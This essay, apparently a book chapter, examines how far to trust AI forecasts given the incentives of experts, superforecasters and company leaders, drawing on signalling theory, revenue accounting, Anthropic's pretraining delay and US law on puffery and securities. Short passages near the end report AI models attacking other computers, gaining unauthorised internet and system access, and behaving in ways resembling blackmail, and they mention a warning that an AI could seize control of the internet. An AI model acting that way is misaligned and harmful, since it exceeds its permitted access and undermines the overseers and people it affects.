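AI experts have been better than the public at forecasting AI. In 2025 the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%, so the experts were wrong by less. The experts have not clearly outperformed superforecasters, who know less about AI but more about forecasting.

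Superforecasters have also been quicker than experts to correct forecasts of AI progress that were too slow. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average rating of AI's likely impact rose by 0.39 points on Silver's ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts' did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Willingness to revise a forecast is a good reason to trust a forecaster, perhaps a better one than their job title.

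Expertise should help most when experts get quick feedback and know something that others don't. An engineer who trains models knows which methods are starting to work and finds out within months whether she was right. She has no special knowledge of how fast hospitals sign contracts, and nobody has had feedback on forecasts of AGI in 2050. Her opinion deserves a lot of weight on claims about next year's models, but on claims about the economy in 2040 it should probably count the same as any other well-informed citizen's.

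The best-informed people often have a stake in the answer. LEAP deliberately includes staff from the leading AI companies. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) comprised 57 people working in industry, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 people at policy think tanks. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between these groups, which is reassuring. But "industry" covers many firms, so a handful of employees from OpenAI or Anthropic could hold unusual views without moving the group's median.

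Experts can have a stake without working for a lab. Someone who chose a career in AI research probably thought the field had a future. Sarma and colleagues list this kind of selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company whose business depends on AI that can do people's jobs. Open Philanthropy, which has funded much work on the dangers of AI, helped pay for LEAP.

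Superforecasters also have a stake in these forecasts. LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to match superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than the experts did, and the institute's summary called them the "most bullish" group. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that description. Many who gave early dates had added that an AI win would mean little, partly because the test has many questions about weather, sport and financial data, and partly because so many AI systems take it that one might win by luck. Good Judgment would lose business if AI replaced its forecasters, so it has a motive to play down the result. But anyone can compare the institute's summary with its full report. Both note that people disagree about what a win would mean, though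 only the report gives their reasons.

So a stake is a reason to check someone's argument, not a reason to ignore it. Lack of a stake isn't enough either, because a panel can be honest and still make one mistake three hundred times. Panelists read the same papers, look at the same METR graph and listen to the same podcasts. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

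σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors of 300 forecasters were uncorrelated, their average would be extremely accurate. Nobody knows the real correlation for LEAP, but at 0.5, the average of all 300 would be about as accurate as the average of two people with uncorrelated errors, and at 0.2, about as accurate as the average of five. Experts, superforecasters and the public all missed in the same direction on FrontierMath, which suggests that the correlation is well above zero.

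Someone who wants a second opinion on a claim like Altman's will therefore learn little from asking another hundred AI researchers after the first three hundred. They would learn more from somebody who relies on different evidence, such as the manager who has to decide whether the clinic's booking system is good enough to use.

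## Who gains from a bold forecast?

A chief executive who says a product is almost ready may know more about it than any outside forecaster, but also gains if people believe him. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker like that.

### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a firm that asks job applicants how good they would be as employees. All of them will say they would be good, so the firm learns nothing. But cheap talk can also be perfectly informative. A taxi driver can believe a passenger who tells him where she wants to go, because neither of them gains if he drives somewhere else.

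Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled the cases in between. Suppose a product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 years away. A chief executive knows the true wait, and investors want to estimate it as accurately as they can. He would like them to think it is three years shorter. If they believed him, he would subtract three years. Knowing this, they would add three years back, so he would subtract six, and so on, which means they cannot believe any exact figure he gives.

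A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the forecaster says "soon" when the wait is under 16 years and "a long way off" when it is longer. Investors who hear "soon" guess 8 years, the middle of that range, and those who hear "a long way off" guess 18. If the true wait is 17 years, he wants them to guess 14. Since 18 is closer to 14 than 8 is, he has no reason to say "soon" instead. The table shows the most that investors can learn as his interests move away from theirs.

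| How much shorter he wants the wait to seem | Most informative messages he can credibly send |
|---|---|
| Not at all | The exact wait |
| 1 year | "Soon" (0 to 10.7 years), "later" (10.7 to 17.3) or "a long way off" (17.3 to 20) |
| 3 years | "Soon" (0 to 16 years) or "a long way off" (16 to 20) |
| 5 years or more | Nothing |

Altman is tempted to overuse "soon", so it is always his vaguest message. His claim that AGI is close is therefore weaker evidence than his January 2025 statement that OpenAI had not built it.

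The model assumes that listeners know how biased the speaker is and correct for it. Some of Altman's listeners surely don't. It also assumes that the speaker makes only one statement, but a chief executive who gives interviews every month has a reputation to lose.

A costly signal is an act that would be expensive for someone who did not believe what it implies. Suppose an AI company offers to build the clinic's booking system for $10,000, payable only if it works, and promises the clinic $20,000 if it doesn't. Each attempt costs the company $3,000. If its systems work 95% of the time, it makes an average profit of $5,500 per clinic. If they work half the time, it loses an average of $8,000. The clinic would learn much more from this offer than from an interview, because only a company with a success rate above about 77% could afford to keep making it.

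### Lying, hoping and believing your own pitch

An exaggerated forecast may be an honest mistake. The Danish economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades trying to distinguish honest errors from dishonest ones in forecasts for large building projects. In a 2002 study of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, he and two colleagues found that nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast. Across the whole sample, costs averaged 28% above forecast, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest errors would go in both directions and shrink as planners learned, and concluded that promoters were deliberately underestimating costs to get their projects approved.

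In later work Flyvbjerg gave more weight to optimism, the common habit of expecting plans to go smoothly. Optimism and deceit need different remedies. An honest optimist may improve if someone shows him how similar projects turned out, but a promoter who misleads people on purpose already knows how they turned out. Critics, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, replied that costs often rise because governments change what they are building after the first estimate, which is neither optimism nor deceit.

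AI company leaders' record of forecasts is too short for a test like Flyvbjerg's, but so far it doesn't look much like systematic lying. Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic over an 18-month period in which nearly everyone else underestimated AI progress.

Even if every founder were honest, the ones we hear from would tend to be too optimistic. Suppose ten founders each estimate how long a technology will take. The true answer is ten years, and their errors are random, with a standard deviation of three years. If investors fund whoever gives the earliest date, the winner's forecast will on average be about five and a half years, which is too short by almost half.

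People may also come to believe their own sales pitch. In an experiment published in 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele told some participants that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well on a test. Those participants became more overconfident about their results, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. A founder who has pitched the same future to investors for ten years has had much more practice and may sincerely believe the forecast, but his sincerity doesn't show that he is right.

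### Forecasts that help to come true

A forecast about a technology can change how that technology develops. Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente and Mads Borup, study how this works. An engineer promises that something will be possible. Funders and colleagues start to plan around the promise, and it gradually becomes a target the engineer has to meet. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers used it to set their schedules, and it held for decades partly because none of them wanted to fall behind it.

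OpenAI has raised money on this basis. The Next Web reported that investors valued the company at $852 billion in a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, on the assumption that it would keep growing fast. It was aiming for $280 billion in revenue by 2030, more than ten times what it was then earning. The money can buy chips and hire researchers, which makes better models more likely, so the forecast helped improve its own chances of coming true.

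This works only where a lack of money is the obstacle. Investors can buy a bigger training run, but they can't make the patients in the rentosertib trial respond sooner. A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. Disappointed funders helped cause the AI winters, and a warning that AI will escape human control might lead governments to prevent that.

### What a company gains in 2026

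Very large sums now depend on such forecasts. On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever, ahead of the $75 billion Musk's SpaceX raised in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By the end of the first day, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, roughly 27 times the $65 billion in annual revenue it had recently been expecting, so most of its value depends on what investors think will happen later.

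When a company's value depends mostly on its future, small changes in what investors believe can change that value by a lot. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a company will be worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth $800 billion. Ignoring the time they would have to wait, they should pay $1.72 trillion for it. If a persuasive interview raises that 10% chance to 12%, the company becomes worth $184 billion more, over twice what Anthropic raised.

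OpenAI hasn't listed yet, but Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) described plans for a market debut as early as this year. In April, Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026) put the company's spending commitments from the previous year at $600 billion and noted concern over whether it could afford them. Altman therefore had a strong financial reason to want investors to expect a lot from OpenAI when he talked about a genie in July.

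Bold forecasts also help with hiring, since many good researchers would rather work on the most important technology in history than on a slightly better search engine. A reputation for caution helps with hiring too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Bold forecasts may also lead customers to sign contracts sooner, if they fear that competitors with better AI will overtake them.

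The effect on regulation is harder to predict. *Making AI Inevitable*, a 2025 study discussed below, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's charge that some chief executives warn about AI because strict rules would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. Other critics say the same kind of talk helps companies avoid regulation. Both could be true of different companies. But if support for regulation and opposition to it count equally as proof of self-interest, no company's behaviour could refute the accusation.

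### How $50 billion became $70 billion

A number that makes a company look good can spread without anyone making it up. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is what it would earn in a year if it kept selling at its recent rate, was $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills (2026) put the figure at $50 billion and explained the difference in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

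Some customers buy AI through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share as revenue. US accounting rules allow both methods. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so someone adjusted OpenAI's revenue figure upwards to match Anthropic's method. The press reported the adjusted figure, and most readers never heard about the adjustment.

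If the adjustment was done properly, the missing $20 billion is money that customers pay and OpenAI's partners keep. The $70 billion is a reasonable estimate of what people spend on OpenAI's models, but not of what OpenAI takes in. It is also the fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's $65 billion, which included sales through partners. Using $50 billion for OpenAI instead would understate its sales relative to Anthropic's.

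The larger figure was most misleading about growth. In August OpenAI's annualised revenue was about to pass $40 billion. Reaching $70 billion by late September would have meant 75% growth in about six weeks, but the like-for-like increase was closer to 25%.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, the Financial Times found that revenue was $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe". Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (2026) attributed the gap to a miscalculation by the investors. Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI meant to deceive the public.

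The press could have caught the problem. Axios had warned on 3 September, in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), that the two companies count some partner sales differently, but Mills says Axios was among the outlets that later reported $70 billion. Existing investors like a high number, and a record figure makes a better story than one with a caveat. Benchmark scores and the share of code "written by AI" can also be repeated without their definitions.

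### Reasons to sound modest

Companies also have reasons to play their technology down. Investors can sue over some false statements. The Straits Times noted growing public unease about AI's risks at the time of Anthropic's listing. A promise to automate most office work may sound like a threat to the people who do it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that calls for new restrictions on AI development were building in Washington. A chief executive who says superintelligence is a year away makes those calls more persuasive.

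High expectations can also hurt a product launch. When Altman asked fans in January 2025 to cut their expectations "100x", some of them believed that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Any product the company could release would have looked like a failure by comparison. His request was probably honest, but it also served the company's interests. Customers may also delay buying if they hear that something far better is coming. In a famous example from 1983, sales of the Osborne Computer Corporation's portable computer fell after the company talked about its next model.

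These pressures don't fully cancel out, because someone raising money this month may care more about investors now than about disappointed users next year.

### Critics, journalists and forecasters have incentives too

Critics make money from sceptical newsletters and books, and one who has told subscribers for three years that AI is a bubble would lose money by changing his mind. Journalists need readers, which helps to explain why Altman's word "singularity" appeared in so many headlines. Safety groups raise money from donors who are worried about AI, so they may find it easier to publish alarming results than reassuring ones. Academics who study the present harms of AI compete with safety groups for attention and grants.

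Even forecasters, who want to be accurate, can get more attention from a bold forecast than from a sensible one. If a hundred people forecast the same quantity and only the closest gets noticed, someone who gives the sensible answer shares the credit with everyone else who gave it. A wild guess is usually wrong, but if it's right, the person who made it gets all the credit. In a 1999 study of American economic forecasts, David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found that the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. AI forecasters with podcasts and newsletters are similarly tempted to predict that transformative AI will come unusually soon or unusually late.

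But a founder who turned out to be wrong might lose billions, while a critic might lose some subscribers. It is reasonable to check both their claims, and to check the founder's more closely.

### Is talk of superintelligence mainly marketing?

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the companies' forecasts are "politics masked as predictions". He observes that the loudest warnings about superintelligence often come from the people building it. These warnings turn immediate questions about worker displacement, biased algorithms and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about a future machine. In his account, they also cast the builders as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, light regulation and a few people making the decisions.

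He may be right that this is the effect. Governments have limited time, and attention to a hypothetical machine leaves less for software that monitors warehouse workers. But the effect of a statement is poor evidence of why someone made it, and even poorer evidence of whether it is true. O'Sullivan also wrote that superintelligence had very little to do with any scientific consensus, which fairly described the experts' disagreements in December 2025. The whole subject is harder to treat as a distraction after 2026, when AI solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

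In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about history. They disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating or level off, and about how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Engineers have no special authority on these questions. Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in an inevitable transformation reinforces itself, because a company that holds it will race to get there first.

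The history of bold forecasts counts somewhat against the theory that they are marketing. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted, based partly on the growth of coal production, that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. The mathematician John von Neumann talked about an approaching singularity in the 1950s. People evidently find this idea convincing without being paid to, though a company can still use a sincerely held idea to sell things.

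Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told the US Congress that outsiders often dismiss AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while the companies' scientists and engineers treat it as a serious goal. If she is right, we would expect the companies to sometimes act on their beliefs to their own disadvantage, and to say much the same in private as in public.

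### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

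Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by speeding ahead, whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone therefore gives something up, which makes its delay more credible than words alone.

The delay in Amodei's plan may involve little sacrifice. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland wants AI companies to pause their research altogether, so he may have reason to play down a smaller step, but he praised other parts of the plan.

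Lifland's estimate of two to three days measures the effect on the world, but a signal's strength depends on how much the sender gives up. Burning a million dollars would be expensive even though it would achieve nothing. Anthropic could lose customers to OpenAI during those six weeks even if the world gained only two or three days. But the reason for Lifland's low estimate also reduces Anthropic's loss. If its researchers keep finding improvements until January, the model they start then will be better than the one they would have started in November, and the company will have lost less than six weeks of its lead.

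Anthropic may have given up more through other steps. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, also described the delay as one of several actions that required sacrifice. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic does it throughout a period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used a model from Lifland's organisation,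 so their result isn't an independent check.

Many people who worry about AI were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

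Investors don't seem to have thought the announcement would hurt the company. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. That rise is worth roughly $130 billion. The price had been volatile since the listing, and other news could have moved it. Still, if the announcement made the people who chose it richer, it wasn't a very costly signal, unless they had expected it to make them poorer.

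Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November, because a delay caused by late chips would look the same to them. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about earlier, temporary changes of pace. He called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

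The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their next model could be dangerous. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Bentley University mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that another Anthropic proposal to slow AI was genuine and said that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". The delay counts somewhat against his view.

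### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of what its leaders believe, because they followed incidents. A firm that didn't believe in superintelligence would also stop its models if they were breaking into other people's computers. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face attack in July had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

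The pauses are better evidence that the technology is powerful, but an agent that can cause an emergency can still be far from able to do whatever a user asks.

### What insiders say when they aren't selling

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It warned of a real risk that AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, two of OpenAI's founders, were among those who added comments. Signing carried fairly little personal risk, since so many colleagues did the same. But many of the signatories presumably own shares in their companies, and a slowdown could lower the value of those shares.

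Four months later, the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff at both companies who doubt that their strongest models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. The report is difficult to explain as an advertisement, because these employees have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and a model that is never sold earns nothing from customers.

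Calling a model "too powerful to release" flatters its developer, so the claim could be a bid for publicity. Anonymous sources also choose what to tell reporters. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, though the fear may well have been sincere.

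Lawsuits can reveal what people wrote before they knew the public would read it. Musk's case against OpenAI brought out a May 2015 email in which Altman told him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, warned Musk that a proposed company structure could give him absolute control over AGI. It's hard to see whom they could have been marketing AGI to when they argued in private about who would control it, before anyone knew how to build it.

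The founders were also thinking about money. In a private journal from 2017, also disclosed in the case, Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. Altman's email was a kind of pitch to a rich man who went on to fund OpenAI. So the documents are good evidence that the founders really believed in AGI and that at least one of them also hoped to get rich, but we can't tell from them whether any particular statement in 2026 was exaggerated.

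### An interested speaker can still be right

An umbrella seller who forecasts rain gains if you believe him. If he forecasts it every morning, his forecast isn't evidence for rain or for dry weather, and it's better to look at the sky.

People often make the mistake of treating a forecast about AI as evidence against itself because the forecaster profits from it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will have a certain product within two years, and then its chief executive announces that it is close. If he would have said so whether or not it was true, she should stay at 20%. Dropping to 5% because he profits from the claim would make sense only if he were more likely to make it when it was false, for example if companies with a working product tended to demonstrate it instead of talking about it.

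Eric Schmidt had invested in AI companies when he made his forecast about AI mathematicians, and Gary Marcus, who dismissed it, had a reputation as a sceptic to protect. A computer-checked proof showed whether a machine would solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and no one could have worked that out from either man's interests.

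## Can a company be held to what it says?

Apple has agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over advertisements for a smarter Siri that wasn't ready. Altman promised far more when he talked about a genie, but he is very unlikely to end up in court over it. Under American law, a company's risk depends on how specific its claim is, whether the claim is about the present or the future, and what the company was selling to the people who heard it. A claim that could lead to an expensive lawsuit deserves more weight, because the company has something to lose by making it.

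### Too vague to be a lie

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and American courts generally don't punish it. In a 1918 case about vacuum cleaners, Judge Learned Hand explained that there is some talk that "no sensible man takes seriously". He counted the seller's glowing praise of its machines as such talk, but not its statement that nobody had sold them before, which was either true or false.

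The surrounding words matter too. In 2000 a federal appeals court decided that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became misleading when the company combined it with specific claims about sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because its rival Pizza Hut hadn't proved that the claims influenced customers.

"A genie that can grant any wish" is a clear case of puffery. If OpenAI instead told the clinic, "Our assistant, on sale today, completes 95% of bookings without human help," a court would treat this as a statement of fact, because the clinic could count the bookings. A company is therefore often safer making a sweeping promise than a specific one.

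The defence is a little embarrassing, though, because a company that calls its own statement puffery is arguing that no sensible person would have believed it. Readers can accept that argument and discount the statement.

### Forecasts for investors

People buy shares because of what they expect to happen, so the rules that protect investors have to deal with forecasts. The main anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, forbids false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and to podcasts as well as official documents. In 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured", a claim about the present that anyone with access to the paperwork could check. The SEC sued, and he and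 Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. A jury later cleared him in a separate shareholder lawsuit.

Forecasts get more protection under a law Congress passed in 1995, partly because companies were keeping their forecasts to themselves for fear of being sued whenever one failed. Shareholders generally can't win a suit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. To rely on warnings in an interview, the speaker has to say that results may differ and point listeners to a document with the details, which is why companies begin their calls with investors with these disclaimers.

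The 1995 law's protection doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, or companies that don't yet file regular public reports. It also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still sue. OpenAI was a private company in July 2026, so the protection didn't cover Altman's remark about the genie. But an investor who sued would still have to show that the remark was more than puffery, that Altman knew it was misleading or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that it caused a loss.

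Saying "I believe" helps a speaker but isn't a complete defence. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it. If Altman told investors he believed a near-omnipotent assistant was close, and didn't mention contrary internal test results, OpenAI could be liable. The 1995 law wouldn't protect the 95% claim, because that claim is about what a product does now.

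### Advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising, meaning ads likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision. It doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead. Sellers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a company that advertised the 95% figure without testing its assistant would be breaking the law even if the figure later turned out to be right.

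The genie promise is safer here too, because it is puffery and nobody could buy the product. But statements in an interview aren't automatically exempt from being treated as marketing. Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising. *Class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, quotes a court order listing the ways the company reaches customers instead, including its website, press conferences and "CEO Elon Musk's personal Twitter account". A court can treat a chief executive's posts as marketing when they help to sell the product.

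### What sellers have had to pay

Customers and regulators have already challenged a good many claims about AI. The five cases below all concern something that was on sale.

| Seller | Words complained of | Where the case stands | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Siri as a "fully fledged AI assistant" | Settled in May 2026 without admitting wrongdoing; awaiting final approval | $250 million |
| Tesla (California regulator) | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Regulator found both misleading in December 2025; Tesla changed its wording and sued to overturn the ruling | No fine |
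| Tesla (car buyers) | Cars sold since October 2016 have the hardware for full self-driving | Appeals court ruled in October 2026 that buyers can't sue as a group for now; no decision on whether the claim was false | Nothing so far |
| DoNotPay, a legal chatbot | "The world's first robot lawyer" | FTC settlement, final in February 2025 | $193,000 |
| Delphia, an investment adviser | AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | SEC settlement in March 2024 | $225,000 |

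Apple's promise was the most like Altman's. iPhone buyers complained that from mid-2024 Apple had described a Siri that would use people's personal data across their apps to "solve everyday problems", according to The Mercury News' *Apple to pay iPhone buyers $250 million*. CTV News reported that the advertising industry's watchdog concluded Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now". Apple had promoted particular phones by naming particular features, so customers could argue that they had paid for something they didn't get.

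The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court, Northern District of California, 2026) followed a hearing on 8 July. Buyers get no money until the judge grants final approval, and *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) lists the final approval hearing for 24 February 2027. Payments start at $25 a phone and could rise to $95. The buyers' lawyers expect at least $61.06, the amount their experts think each buyer overpaid.

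The settlement can pay what sounds like full compensation only because most people won't file a claim. Roughly 37 million phones qualify, so if each buyer overpaid by $61.06, the total would be about $2.3 billion, nine times the $250 million settlement. Apple made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the settlement is less than one day's profit.

A separate shareholder lawsuit may cost Apple more. The shareholders, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, blame the Siri delays for billions of dollars in stock-market losses, AppleInsider reports. In February 2026 Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit, calling the fraud claim a "massive and unsupported leap".

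Tesla has paid nothing in either of its cases. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to the names of Tesla's driver-assistance features and to a line on its website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The department instead gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot". Tesla dropped the word from its marketing in California and kept its licences (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla also sued over the ruling, complaining that it unfairly portrayed the company as a fraud (Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

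Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the car buyers lost their right to sue as a group because they couldn't show that all of them had seen the claim about hardware. This gives companies an odd incentive to spread a claim across a website, a press conference and the chief executive's posts rather than print it on every box, where every buyer would see it. When different buyers see different parts of a claim, they will find it harder to sue together, and few would hire a lawyer on their own over a few hundred dollars.

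DoNotPay and Delphia were small companies that made claims about what their software already did. DoNotPay sold legal help to people like the tenant worried about eviction, and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot was as good as a human lawyer. Delphia said it used its clients' data to improve its AI's predictions, but the SEC found that it hadn't.

European rules also tolerate obvious exaggeration, but they can be tougher on factual claims. EU authorities can require a trader to prove a claim, and can treat it as inaccurate if the trader doesn't provide proof. Since April 2025, Britain's competition regulator has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. In October 2026 Tesla dropped its "self-driving" branding to appease European regulators, according to a Claims Journal headline. These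 rules would do little about a podcast remark on a product that isn't for sale yet.

### The interview and the prospectus

In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. A month later, Anthropic had to describe similar dangers in its IPO prospectus. In a passage that gives no date, it wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Amodei has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The matching passage in the prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but gives no probability (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

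The difference is probably mostly legal. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company over a false statement in its prospectus, even if it was an honest mistake. A prediction that something "could" happen hardly ever turns out to be false, unlike one that it will happen "within six to twelve months." So Anthropic risks more by what it writes in a prospectus, but Amodei's interviews are more useful for testing its forecasts.

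The length of the warnings isn't a good measure of the danger either. Anthropic's "risk factors" section, which covers what could hurt investors, takes up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. A company loses little by listing one more risk, and the list may protect it if the risk comes true. Still, most companies go public without mentioning human extinction, so legal caution doesn't fully explain why Anthropic told investors that people inside the company share the worry about existential risk.

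A prospectus is most useful for learning what has already happened. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Leaving such things out can lead to a lawsuit. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened.

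In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's IPO, when the rules limit what a company can say about itself, and Google had to add the whole interview to its prospectus. Anthropic was more cautious when it announced its IPO plans in June 2026. It used a few dry sentences, gave no price, and said the announcement was not an offer to sell securities.

When OpenAI sells shares to the public, readers can search its prospectus for a promise like the genie. If the promise appears with a date and a way to measure it, that would be much better evidence than the podcast, because buyers can sue over what a prospectus says. The promise's absence would be weaker evidence, because lawyers cut claims they can't prove even when the claims are true.

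### When AGI was a term in a contract

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong financial reason to agree on what AGI was, because a clause in their contract would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes what became of the clause.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a reasonable description but a poor basis for a contract, because it includes no test. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. Under that definition, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

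Profit can at least be measured, but it is a poor test of whether a company has built AGI. Apple makes more than $100 billion in profit in a year without having built it, and a machine that could do every human job might never earn that much if competitors sold similar machines cheaply.

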